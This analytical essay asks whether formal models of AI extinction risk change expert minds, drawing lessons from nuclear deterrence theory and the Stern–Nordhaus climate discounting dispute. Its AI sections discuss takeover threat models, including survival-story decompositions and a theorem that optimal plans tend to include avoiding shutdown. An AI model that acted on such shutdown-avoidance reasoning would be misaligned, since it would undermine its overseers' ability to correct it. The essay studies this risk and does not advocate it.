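# Does Formalizing AI Risk Arguments Change Expert Minds or Only Clarify Disputes?

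## What is a formal risk argument, and how would we know it had changed a mind?

A formal risk argument sets out the case for or against some danger so explicitly that a reader can check every assumption and every step to the conclusion, usually with the help of numbers or symbols. Formalization means restating an ordinary argument in this way. Strategists have formalized arguments about nuclear war, and economists have formalized arguments about climate change. A smaller and newer literature covers the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Much of the AI work rests on the hope that formalizing an argument will bring people who disagree closer together, or at least help them find out what they disagree about.

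Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded the company AMI Labs, regards any such figure as a wild guess and thinks the catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Scribner (2026), who reports both views in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all*, warns that "doom" means human extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization, or a loss of human control, to others. Some of the gap may therefore come from different definitions, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

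Yampolskiy offers a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Credence differs from chance in the sense of a countable frequency. Randall and Ogland-Hand (2023), in *Chance and Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, trace this distinction to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. There is no such frequency for AI catastrophe, because we have no set of earlier civilizations in which to count cases. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling."

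It is easier to argue about the reasons behind gut feelings than about the feelings themselves. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of large language models to extract the premises from interviews that Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy gave to Lex Fridman. In their reconstruction, LeCun expects personal AI assistants to screen out persuasive attacks by other AIs, much as a spam filter screens mail. He also expects new techniques to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second try after a failure. The two agree about what present systems can do, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how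 quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

### Four kinds of formalization

The plainest kind is a list of numbered premises with a probability on each. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, name four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity bans the research; the AI's goals keep it from destroying people; or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. Writing F₁ to F₄ for the four failures, the chance of destruction is

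P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃),

where the bar means "given that". With a 50% chance of failure at every step, this comes to 6.25%. Splitting one probability into a chain of conditional probabilities and multiplying them is decomposition.

A theorem is stricter, because it comes with a proof that its conclusion follows from stated conditions. For example, a theorem might show that in a certain class of decision problems, the best plan for most possible goals includes avoiding being switched off. Anyone who accepts the conditions has to accept the conclusion, so the disagreement shifts to whether real AI systems meet the conditions.

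A game-theoretic model describes rational players who each consider what the others might do when choosing. For example, two companies may both skip safety tests because each gains by skipping them no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did.

In a simulation or growth model, the author writes equations for how some quantity changes and runs them. For example, the author might make the speed of AI progress depend on how good AI already is, then see whether progress takes off or levels out. A simulation can also carry uncertainty through to the answer. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates does this by using whole distributions of values where a simpler calculation would use single numbers. Bates presents the result as correct "given certain structural assumptions", a condition that applies to every model of these four kinds, whether or not its author states it.

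### Belief change, clarification and false precision

A sceptic about AI risk who reads a formal risk argument might change their credence, which is belief change. To show this, a researcher has to ask for the credence before and after the reading, in the same words, and ask the same questions of a comparison group that reads something else. Without the comparison group, the researcher can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of that week's news, such as the public statements by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone.

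The sceptic might instead keep the same credence but understand the dispute better. One sign of this clarification is that the disputants can name the premise that divides them. *Double Crux*, a reference page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines the usual term, a crux, as a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Suppose two people disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming, and one of them believes it has crocodiles in it. If changing either person's mind about the crocodiles would also change that person's mind about swimming, the crocodiles are a "double crux". An essay of the same name recommends treating a dispute as a clash of models rather than outputs. Setting Yampolskiy's 99.99% against LeCun's nuclear comparison, for example, is a clash of outputs.

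Clarification should also leave each side able to state the other side's view correctly. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on the site Econlib (2011), proposed an "ideological Turing test" for this, which a person passes by stating an opposing position as well as its supporters do. Caplan also concluded that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it properly and still reject it. That seems too hasty for a dispute like the one over AI, because able people on both sides might pass, and the rule would then count against both positions.

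Koçak and colleagues argue that a map of a dispute can help undecided members of the public even when the original opponents do not change their minds. Their own map is an example, since LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose dispute it covers, took no part in making it. A study that reports clarification therefore has to specify whose understanding improved.

The sceptic might instead become more confident without becoming more accurate. False precision, which means stating a result more exactly than the evidence warrants, can have this effect on readers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes this criticism of a forecast by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk writes that the figure "sounds scientific" and so lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. *AI existential risk probabilities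 are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, raises the same concern about governments' use of such forecasts, but concedes that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

It is hard to test extinction forecasts for false precision, because if extinction happened, no one would be left to score them. Researchers can instead score the same people on questions that resolve in a year or two. They can also check whether readers narrow their range of estimates after seeing a model that contains no new evidence.

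Explicit steps at least let readers catch mistakes that they couldn't find in a gut feeling. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each of four survival stories a chance of between 5% and 25%, and they report that the chance of destruction then lies between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

### Disputes about the numbers and disputes about the model

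Two people who accept the four survival stories may still assign them different probabilities. This is parameter disagreement, a dispute over the values put into a model whose form both sides accept. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a pessimist gives each story a 10% chance of succeeding and arrives at a 66% chance of destruction (0.9⁴), while a strong optimist gives each story a 90% chance and arrives at 0.01% (0.1⁴). Their failure probabilities differ by a factor of nine for each story, which becomes a factor of 6,561 (9⁴) when the four are multiplied together.

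A model helps with this sort of dispute because the pessimist can substitute the optimist's values one at a time and see how the total changes. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's value for one story, say that the AI's goals will keep it from destroying people, and kept their own values for the other three, their total would fall from 66% to about 7%. Both would then know that this story is worth debating, even if they agreed only on the multiplication.

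Structural disagreement is a dispute over the form of the model itself, such as which premises or pathways it contains, so changing the values does not resolve it. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their four stories may not be the only ones and that one could add an option for "other survival stories". A fifth story with an even chance of success would halve every figure in the last two paragraphs, but it is unclear how anyone could assign a probability to a story nobody has thought of. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of a well-known chain of premises by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, with a slider for each probability. Some of the reviewers' entries are blank because those reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of breaking up the problem, an objection they could not express with the sliders.

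Varying a model's inputs will not reveal an error in its form, and even a small error of this kind can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* describes work by Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley and colleagues on the "hawkmoth effect", in which a slight mistake in the structure of nonlinear equations can make the resulting probability forecasts misleading. William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg replied that more work is needed to show that the effect is a serious problem for climate projections. Nobody disputes that a probability from a model is conditional on the model.

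People do sometimes agree on a structure. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites a decades-long deadlock among environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Using a model, they turned their attention to particular assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organizations came to support the same plan, which California then wrote into law. The case is encouraging, but it comes from advocates of modelling and has no comparison group. Agreeing on a plan also did not require the parties to agree in their beliefs.

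### Why a good argument may leave people apart

If a decomposition leaves out the most likely way for things to go well and raises a reader's credence from 1% to 30%, the formalization has changed the reader's mind for the worse. Belief change by itself is therefore neither a success nor a failure, and some authors do not aim for it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) disclaims any attempt to persuade readers of a particular position. He describes the debate as layers: the objections that occur to everyone first, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. He wants people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons to learn that answers exist and that they need to respond to those answers, but they could learn both and keep the same credence.

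Inferring that someone who stays unmoved must be stubborn is no safer. Suppose two people judge an argument to be four times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by four, which takes someone who began at 50% to 80% and someone who began at 1% to just under 4%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 76. They remain apart because they started with different beliefs, and Randall and Ogland-Hand remark that a starting belief may rest on theory and observation or may be only a hunch.

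A sceptic may also doubt the argument without finding a particular flaw in it. They may object that it is "a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive" (it needs many things to be true at once), as *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts it, and that arguments of this kind often fail in ways nobody foresaw. This is a reasonable ground for changing one's mind only a little. But if the sceptic would object this way whatever the argument contained, no formalization could change their mind, and its failure to do so is no evidence about the argument's quality. The article suggests asking how similar objections have fared in other fields.

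### Why look at nuclear strategy and climate economics

Nuclear strategy and climate economics are the obvious fields to ask about, because in both the stakes are enormous, the worst outcome has few precedents or none, and officials have relied on formal models for decades. Alain Enthoven, the Pentagon's chief systems analyst in the early 1960s, told the Naval War College that "dispassionate, cold analysis" of warfare had no sensible alternative in the nuclear age. According to *Defense*, Time's profile of Enthoven, generals and admirals reacted badly.

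Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which represent the economy and the climate together, to weigh the cost of emissions against the cost of cutting them. They have argued about the inputs, often using a short formula for discounting the future called the Ramsey rule, and about whether the models deserve any trust at all. Randall and Ogland-Hand report that Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock consider the models essential to informed policy, John Weyant values them especially for working out what follows from particular assumptions, and Robert Pindyck considers them fundamentally misleading rhetorical devices.

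The comparison with AI is weak in places. Climate modellers study a process that is already under way and can be measured, and scientists had worked out from basic physics that carbon dioxide would warm the planet before anyone had a computer model. Nuclear strategists could count real weapons and faced human opponents, although they could never rerun the Cold War to see whether deterrence had kept the peace. People who model an AI catastrophe are describing systems that nobody has built yet. They also start much further apart. One expert may give a premise 15% where another gives it 80%, a spread that *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls abnormal in other domains. Strategists and economists had more information to work with, so cases where formal models failed to change their minds are better evidence about AI than cases where the models succeeded.

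## Did mathematical models of deterrence change minds about nuclear strategy?

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were each acquiring the power to destroy the other's cities, and American strategists worried that a war might start even though neither government wanted one. Many of them worked at or with the RAND Corporation, a California research organization that advised the US Air Force. In one RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could drive two rational governments to attack each other.

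Schelling (1980) reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Nuclear powers are in the same position if whoever strikes first can destroy much of the other's force on the ground.

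### A threshold for striking first

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose a government puts the cost of peace at 0, the cost of striking first at a, the cost of being struck first at b, and the cost of a simultaneous attack at c, where a is less than c and c is less than b. It believes that its rival will strike with probability p. If it holds back, its expected cost is pb. If it strikes, its expected cost is (1 − p)a + pc, since it catches the rival by surprise unless the rival is striking too. Holding back is therefore the cheaper choice as long as

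p < a/(a + b − c).

With a = 20, b = 100 and c = 80, the threshold is 20/40, or 50%. If the government moves its bombers into shelters, a surprise attack would do it less harm, so b falls to 85 and the threshold rises to 20/25, or 80%. The government can now hold its fire after a much more alarming radar report, even though it has no more bombers and no better opinion of its rival than before.

The shelters also change the rival's calculation, which makes both sides safer. More bombers would survive a surprise attack and be able to retaliate, so the rival would lose more by striking first. If that loss rises from 20 to 60 while the rival's other losses stay at 100 and 80, the rival's threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

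Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out the same threshold and called it the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) he applied it to a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. Because the Soviet Union could destroy these missiles without warning, they would add little to Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first, but a lot if the United States did. In the notation above, the Soviet a might rise from 20 to 22 and the Soviet b from 100 to 120. The Soviet threshold would then fall from 50% to about 35%, so the new American weapons would make a Soviet attack more likely.

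This is why the vulnerability of weapons can matter more than their number. Schelling observes that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving. But numbers still matter. In another of his examples, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate effectively. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles if the defender has 200, more than 800 if the defender has 400, and more than 2,400 if the defender has 800. On these assumptions, a treaty that allowed both sides many missiles would be safer than one that allowed them few. Schelling warns that the example is too specialized to be a strong argument for arms races, but it undermines the assumption that fewer weapons always mean less danger.

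Nobody could measure a, b or c for a nuclear war, so a threshold of 50% or 80% is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. Ellsberg acknowledged this, describing his scheme as at most "a machine for asking useful questions" and for testing other people's answers. He also complained that officials tended to reject such frameworks as too simple, then make decisions using much cruder models that they never wrote down. This is a fair defence of formalization as a way to clarify thinking, but it gives officials no reason to trust the numbers.

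### The spiral that did not appear

Schelling's mathematics also produced a result that goes against the story of the burglar. The intuitive idea was that each side worries about the other's temptation to strike, then about the other's worry, and the danger grows with every round. To test this, Schelling gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being caught by surprise −0.5. He then added a known probability that each side would attack irrationally or by accident.

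When that probability was 20% on each side, both players still did best to hold back, and their fear of each other added nothing to the danger. When it was 80% on each side, both chose to attack. The change came at a threshold of 50%, not through a gradual spiral. If the basic danger was too small to justify an attack, both players could see that, and neither had any reason to fear that the other would attack out of fear.

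Schelling got the spiral back with a different model, in which a warning system can miss an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will want its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes a false alarm more likely to start a war, which gives the other government a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

Whether this process dies down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that each rise of one percentage point in one side's chance of a mistaken attack raises the other side's chance by half a point. An initial rise of one point on one side then leads to a further rise of a quarter of a point on that same side, then a sixteenth, and the total settles at about 1.33 points. If each side reacts by 1.2 points instead, the first further rise is 1.44 points and the danger keeps growing. Schelling calls the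 system stable in the first case and explosive in the second.

Economists use the same reasoning to work out whether a change in spending will die away or keep raising national income. The historian Benjamin Wilson found in 2019 that Schelling's idea of stability came from this reasoning. Schelling had trained as a macroeconomic modeller in the 1940s, and halfway through the 1958 paper he switched from a game between two calculating players to a model of this economic kind. Francis Gavin draws on Wilson's research in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) to point out that early strategists from different disciplines meant different things by "stability". Wilson also found that other strategists took up the word quickly because it helped them justify deployments they already favoured, so to that extent the idea spread without having to change their minds.

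Readers did not welcome one of the paper's conclusions in the same way. In Schelling's symmetrical case, the best agreement for both sides is to have no warning systems, since this removes the danger of false alarms. The strategists at RAND did not accept this, and both superpowers kept building warning radars. If the mathematics had been what persuaded Schelling's readers, they should have found this conclusion as hard to ignore as the others.

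The most widely read texts contained little mathematics. Schelling's next chapter, on surprise attack and disarmament, relies on gunfighters in the Old West, hostages and simple arithmetic. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an article in ordinary prose by the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, made the best-known case that American forces were vulnerable. Ellsberg wrote that his scheme was partly an attempt to formalize Wohlstetter's points, so in this case the prose argument came first.

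### Von Neumann's war

According to Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, John von Neumann, who helped found game theory, used the same sort of reasoning to reach the far more alarming conclusion that rational, self-interested players have no defensible choice but to attack at once. He saw the contest with the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The example of two companies that both skip safety tests has the same form.

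In the notation of the worked example, von Neumann's position amounts to assuming that *a* is negative. A government would then be better off after a successful first strike than at peace, and waiting would not be worthwhile however unlikely an enemy attack was. Schelling assumed that *a* was positive, which made peace the best outcome for both sides. In these terms, the two men disagreed about the sign of a single quantity. That sign depends largely on whether a surprise attack could destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons, which was easier to believe in the late 1940s than after both sides had built large arsenals.

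Field instead thinks that von Neumann reasoned correctly from a false assumption, that leaders care only about themselves. He cites laboratory experiments in which many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. On this view, nobody can defend deterrence as a strategy for purely selfish players. That seems too strong, because a completely selfish leader who expects a few surviving bombs to land on his capital has good reason to prefer peace, and the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

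The war that von Neumann expected did not happen, which counts heavily against a model that made it almost certain. The absence of war is much weaker evidence for the alternatives. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 67% chance of avoiding one for forty years. A long peace is therefore compatible with either a stable balance or a dangerous one combined with some luck.

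Von Neumann's argument did not persuade the people who could have acted on it, either. According to Field, support for a preventive attack extended well beyond the political fringe, and Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered one. Neither was willing to approve an unprovoked nuclear attack. The argument was logically valid, but a president had no reason to accept its conclusion if he doubted its assumptions or would not kill millions of people under any assumptions.

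### Bomber bases, the hotline and Berlin

The strongest evidence that RAND changed official minds comes from a study of bomber bases that Wohlstetter and his colleagues completed in 1954. The Air Force planned to send many of its medium-range bombers to overseas bases if war came. These bases shortened the flight to Soviet targets but also put the parked bombers within easy reach of a Soviet attack. Wohlstetter's team compared several arrangements by estimating the distances, the fuel and construction costs, and the likely losses to a surprise attack. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. Wohlstetter gave about ninety briefings on the study, and the Air Force adopted its main recommendation.

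This analysis was formal, but it did not depend on any theorem about rational players. The team had collected facts about particular aircraft and airfields, which an officer could check. The briefings also gave Wohlstetter dozens of chances to hear and answer objections. The study probably changed some beliefs as well as a policy, though nobody recorded what the officers thought before and after.

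It also helped that his conclusions suited part of his audience. When an Air Force magazine reprinted *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1959, its editor presented the article as an answer to people who wanted to divert money from the strategic striking force to other missions. Readers who already wanted to spend more on that force could welcome an argument for protecting it without changing their minds.

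In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling wrote of a "widespread change" in thinking about arms control over the previous year or so. He attributed much of it to official interest in preventing surprise attack, the subject of an international conference in Geneva in 1958. So diplomats were already working on the problem when the strategists offered them a way to think about it.

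People often count the hotline between Washington and Moscow among the strategists' achievements. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling had suggested that the two sides arrange to handle emergencies that might escalate into an unintended war. The governments agreed to set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to get through. Schelling's concept of a war that neither side wanted may have prepared officials to see slow communication as a danger, but they learned how slow it was from the crisis, and no part of the case for a faster link required a calculation.

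A memo Schelling sent to President Kennedy in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, is better documented. Gavin reports that Kennedy read it over a weekend, and that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted on the document that it had made a "deep impression". Schelling argued that if the United States ever used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should do so to signal its resolve and the growing risk of general war, with destruction of the target incidental. The argument was conceptual, and the episode shows that a theorist could get a president's attention, but not that Kennedy came to agree.

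Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, saw a gap in Schelling's reasoning. If the United States used three weapons to demonstrate its resolve, the Soviet Union might reply with six and the United States with twelve, until someone decided that an all-out first strike made more sense. Schelling's memo on Berlin also advised using the pressures that could push either side into war, which is hard to reconcile with his writing on surprise attack, where he wanted to remove them.

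The concept of bargaining through limited violence had a larger effect in Vietnam. John McNaughton, a friend and protégé of Schelling's at the Pentagon, helped plan a bombing campaign meant to change North Vietnam's behaviour by gradually inflicting more pain. Gavin calls the result one of the most tragic operations in American military history. If Schelling's ideas did guide the planners, formal strategists influenced policy and made it worse. The planners had adopted the concept without good evidence of how the government in Hanoi would respond.

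### The treaty on missile defence

The influence can be traced furthest in the case of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on defences against each other's missiles. The strategists thought such defences could make war more likely, and the threshold formula helps to explain why. If a defence cannot stop a full-scale attack but can stop the few missiles the other side has left after a first strike, the attacker's loss from striking first might fall from 20 to 5. The threshold would then drop from 50% to 20%. The other side would see this and have more reason to fear an attack.

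Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, made an argument of this kind to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. He said that if the Soviet Union built missile defences, the United States would have to build more offensive missiles to overcome them. Kosygin angrily rejected this, replying that defence was moral and attack was immoral. McNamara failed to persuade him, even though the argument was clear and he had Kosygin's full attention.

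Yet within five years the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler credited an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share knowledge and policy aims. In his account, American strategists and scientists developed the idea of arms control, brought it into the Kennedy administration, and passed it on to Soviet scientists at private meetings over many years. Those scientists then argued for it within the Soviet system. If Adler is right, the Soviet side changed its view because people it trusted explained the idea repeatedly, and McNamara's single presentation failed because it lacked that preparation.

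But a government can sign a treaty without believing the theory behind it. Soviet leaders had other reasons to want limits, including the expense of missile defence and the prospect of competing with American technology. The evidence that beliefs didn't change is even clearer on the American side. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin quotes the historian James Cameron's judgement that President Nixon "hated MAD". MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Nixon signed agreements based on it because the war in Vietnam and pressure on the military budget left him few alternatives.

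Both governments' next actions also fit poorly with the idea that they had adopted the strategists' way of thinking. The United States spent heavily on fast, accurate missiles of the sort most useful for destroying an opponent's weapons before launch. Its Navy also got better at tracking Soviet submarines, with considerable success, even though Schelling had argued that submarines nobody could find would reassure both sides. He had argued that Americans should half hope the detection problem had no solution, although he accepted that the Navy had to keep looking for one.

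### How much did the strategists matter?

Gavin concludes from this record that the famous strategists' ideas often bore little resemblance to the weapons the United States bought or its plans for using them. He quotes the historian Bruce Kuklick, who wrote that the strategists "groped in the dark" and that their ideas "had little causal impact". Another historian, David Alan Rosenberg, holds that nuclear strategy consists of decisions about war plans, budgets and forces, not concepts. The theorists did badly by that standard, but it excludes any influence they had on how a president thought about a crisis. Such thinking could have mattered more than the war plans when a president had to choose what to do.

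In *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End* (2019), the political scientist Michael Desch argues that social scientists seldom shaped doctrine or operational plans directly, but gave presidents and senior officials "mental road maps" for confrontations with other nuclear powers. He thinks they lost even this influence when they began to care more about logical rigour and sophisticated methods than about concrete problems. According to the *Book Review Roundtable Cult of the Irrelevant*, the political scientist Bridget Coggins was unconvinced and thinks that academics still influence policy, but in different ways.

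Desch's account fits the episodes better than Kuklick's does. An official who had learned to ask whether a weapon could survive an attack would not have got that question from simply counting bombers. But it is hard to tell how much of this the officials owed to the strategists. In 1956, two years before Schelling's paper, the Navy began its Polaris programme, which put missiles on submarines that were very hard to find. Officials could arrive at a policy that the theory favoured without relying on the theory.

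Gavin's more basic objection is to the form of the models. Schelling and his colleagues treated the characteristics of weapons as the main source of the danger of war. They cited Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the First World War as examples of how surprise and rapid mobilization could cause a war. Gavin replies that political conflict had made war between the United States and Japan very likely well before Pearl Harbor, and that most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices. He adds that relations between the superpowers improved in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and got worse in the 1970s, after the treaties had supposedly made the balance stable.

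The threshold formula reduces all of this politics to p, the chance that the rival will strike. It gives the level at which p becomes dangerous, but not what makes p rise or fall. If Gavin is right, the strategists concentrated on the threshold when p mattered more. This disagreement is structural, so better estimates of a, b and c could not have settled it. A historian and a strategist could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether an arms treaty or a political settlement over Berlin would do more to prevent a war.

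### The quarrel over formal theory

According to Field, leading analysts had begun to lose faith by the end of the 1960s that game theory could guide nuclear strategy. Academic political scientists went on developing it, and in 1999 Stephen Walt attacked the results in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* He judged theories by their logical consistency, originality and fit with the evidence. He granted that the recent formal work on security was consistent, but found that much of it restated familiar ideas in mathematics and that formal theorists seldom tested their work properly. He also pointed out that the earlier strategists, whose work had mattered far more, had used very little mathematics.

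Several formal theorists replied in the same journal later that year. Frank Zagare objected to treating consistency as just one virtue among several. However original a theory is, if it contradicts itself it can be made to fit any event, so no evidence can count against it. His example was deterrence theory, whose classic texts assumed that leaders were rational and that a threat to retaliate would restrain them. But once an attack has happened, retaliating may only bring further destruction, so a rational leader might not do it, and the threat should then deter nobody. Zagare thought that strategists had been able to leave this contradiction unresolved for decades because they made their arguments in prose.

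Robert Powell defended modelling as a repeated process in which the modeller derives a claim about the world from a model, tests it against the evidence, and revises the assumptions. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow argued that consistency has to come first, and they disputed Walt's view that formal work had produced little that was new.

Schelling's 1958 paper gives some support to both camps. He discovered that his spiral of fear did not follow from his initial assumptions, which he probably would not have learned from the burglar story alone, and this is the benefit Zagare had in mind. But the officials who took up Schelling's ideas took them from the stories and examples, as one would expect from Walt's argument, and few of them are likely to have known that the spiral needed a second model. Formal work can therefore correct the person who does it without much affecting the people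 who later use the conclusion. Walt answered his critics in the same issue and did not change his mind.

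## What did a simple equation reveal about the Stern–Nordhaus dispute over climate policy?

In late 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change by a team under the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern called for immediate, sharp cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Without them, his team estimated, the costs and risks of climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of world output every year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built an influential integrated assessment model in the early 1990s, recommended starting with modest cuts and deepening them over several decades.

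Stern and Nordhaus both compared the costs and benefits of cutting emissions, using models with much the same structure. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) thought some of Stern's damage estimates were too high, but he traced most of the difference between them to one assumption about how heavily to discount the future. They also used the same formula to calculate the discount rate. The nuclear strategists and their historian critics had no comparable formula, because they disagreed about which quantities mattered.

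### Discounting over a century

Money today is worth more than the same sum later because it can earn interest. In an example from *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), £103 a year from now has a present value of £100 if the interest rate is 3%. Governments convert the future costs and benefits of public projects to present values in the same way, using a yearly rate called the social discount rate.

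The choice of discount rate hardly matters over a year or two, but it can decide the result over a century. Stern's central rate was 1.4%, while Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, give Nordhaus's long-run rate as 4.5%. Damage of $100 a century from now has a present value of 100/1.014¹⁰⁰, or about $25, at Stern's rate and $1.23 at Nordhaus's. Those amounts are the most that each would spend today to prevent the damage.

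Much smaller differences in the discount rate matter when governments set a social cost of carbon, the estimated dollar harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. New York State raised its figure from $40 to $125 when it used a rate of 2% instead of 3%, according to *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023).

The formula that Stern and Nordhaus shared is the Ramsey rule, which comes from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

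r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which we discount people's welfare merely because they live later. The welfare of someone living a century from now counts about 90% as much as ours if δ is 0.1% a year, but only about 23% as much if δ is 1.5%.

The second term, ηg, allows for the likelihood that future people will be richer. Here g is the annual growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. An extra dollar therefore loses value at a rate of ηg a year because of growth, and adding δ gives the full rate at which future dollars lose value.

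The r on the left is the return on capital. The two sides are equal in an economy that saves the right amount. People could do better by saving more if r were higher, or by saving less if it were lower.

A high η represents a strong dislike of inequality. If future generations are going to be richer than we are, that dislike is a reason to do less for them, so a high η raises the discount rate.

### Which terms produce the gap?

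Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1, and expected consumption per person to grow by 1.3% a year over the next two centuries, so his discount rate is 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. Nordhaus changed his values several times. *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* takes a later set from his models, with δ at 1.5%, η at 1.45 and growth at 2%. These give 1.5 + 1.45 × 2 = 4.4%, close to his long-run rate.

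Changing Stern's values one at a time shows where the 3-percentage-point difference between 1.4% and 4.4% comes from. Raising δ to 1.5% adds 1.4 points, raising growth to 2% adds 0.7, and raising η to 1.45 adds about 0.6. The remaining 0.3 appears only when η and growth rise together, because the formula multiplies them. Growth is a matter for forecasting, so better evidence could in principle settle that part of the gap. But δ alone accounts for nearly half of the gap, and no measurement of the economy can establish how much a person's welfare ought to count.

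Stern chose 0.1% for ethical reasons. He thought it indefensible to care less about people because they are born later, so he discounted future welfare only for the chance that humanity dies out. Taken literally, 0.1% a year implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction within a century. Nordhaus complained that the Review justified the figure "only vaguely".

### Stern's ethics with Nordhaus's policy

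So far this looks like a disagreement over the parameter δ. Nordhaus tested that by running his model three times. With his usual assumptions, including a δ that started at 3%, the best carbon price in 2005 was about $17 per ton of carbon (a ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide). When he changed only δ, to Stern's 0.1%, the price rose to $159. The Review's figure was $311, and Nordhaus could not explain the remaining difference because the Review used a different model.

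In the third run he kept δ at 0.1% but raised η from 1 to 2.25, and the price fell back to just under $20. With the higher η, a planner who cares almost as much about future generations as about the present one would follow nearly the same policy as Nordhaus.

Nordhaus chose 2.25 because it made the model match actual returns on investment. In his simplified illustration, capital returns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%. The Ramsey rule then requires δ + 2η to equal 5, which many pairs of values satisfy, including a δ of 3% with an η of 1 and a δ of zero with an η of 2.5. He had used a δ of 3% since the early 1990s because η was 1, the only value with which his software could solve the model. It was therefore a mistake to read the 3% as his opinion of what we owe our descendants.

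Stern and Nordhaus therefore disagreed mainly about whether the discount rate has to match market returns. Stern calculated his rate from the right-hand side of the equation, choosing δ and η on ethical grounds. Nordhaus started from r, on the left, and chose δ and η to fit it. Both accepted the formula but used it differently, which is closer to a structural disagreement than to a parameter disagreement. Terminology obscured this, because Nordhaus used "social discount rate" for δ alone in his 2006 paper. The "near-zero" rate he attacks is Stern's δ of 0.1%, not his full discount rate of 1.4%.

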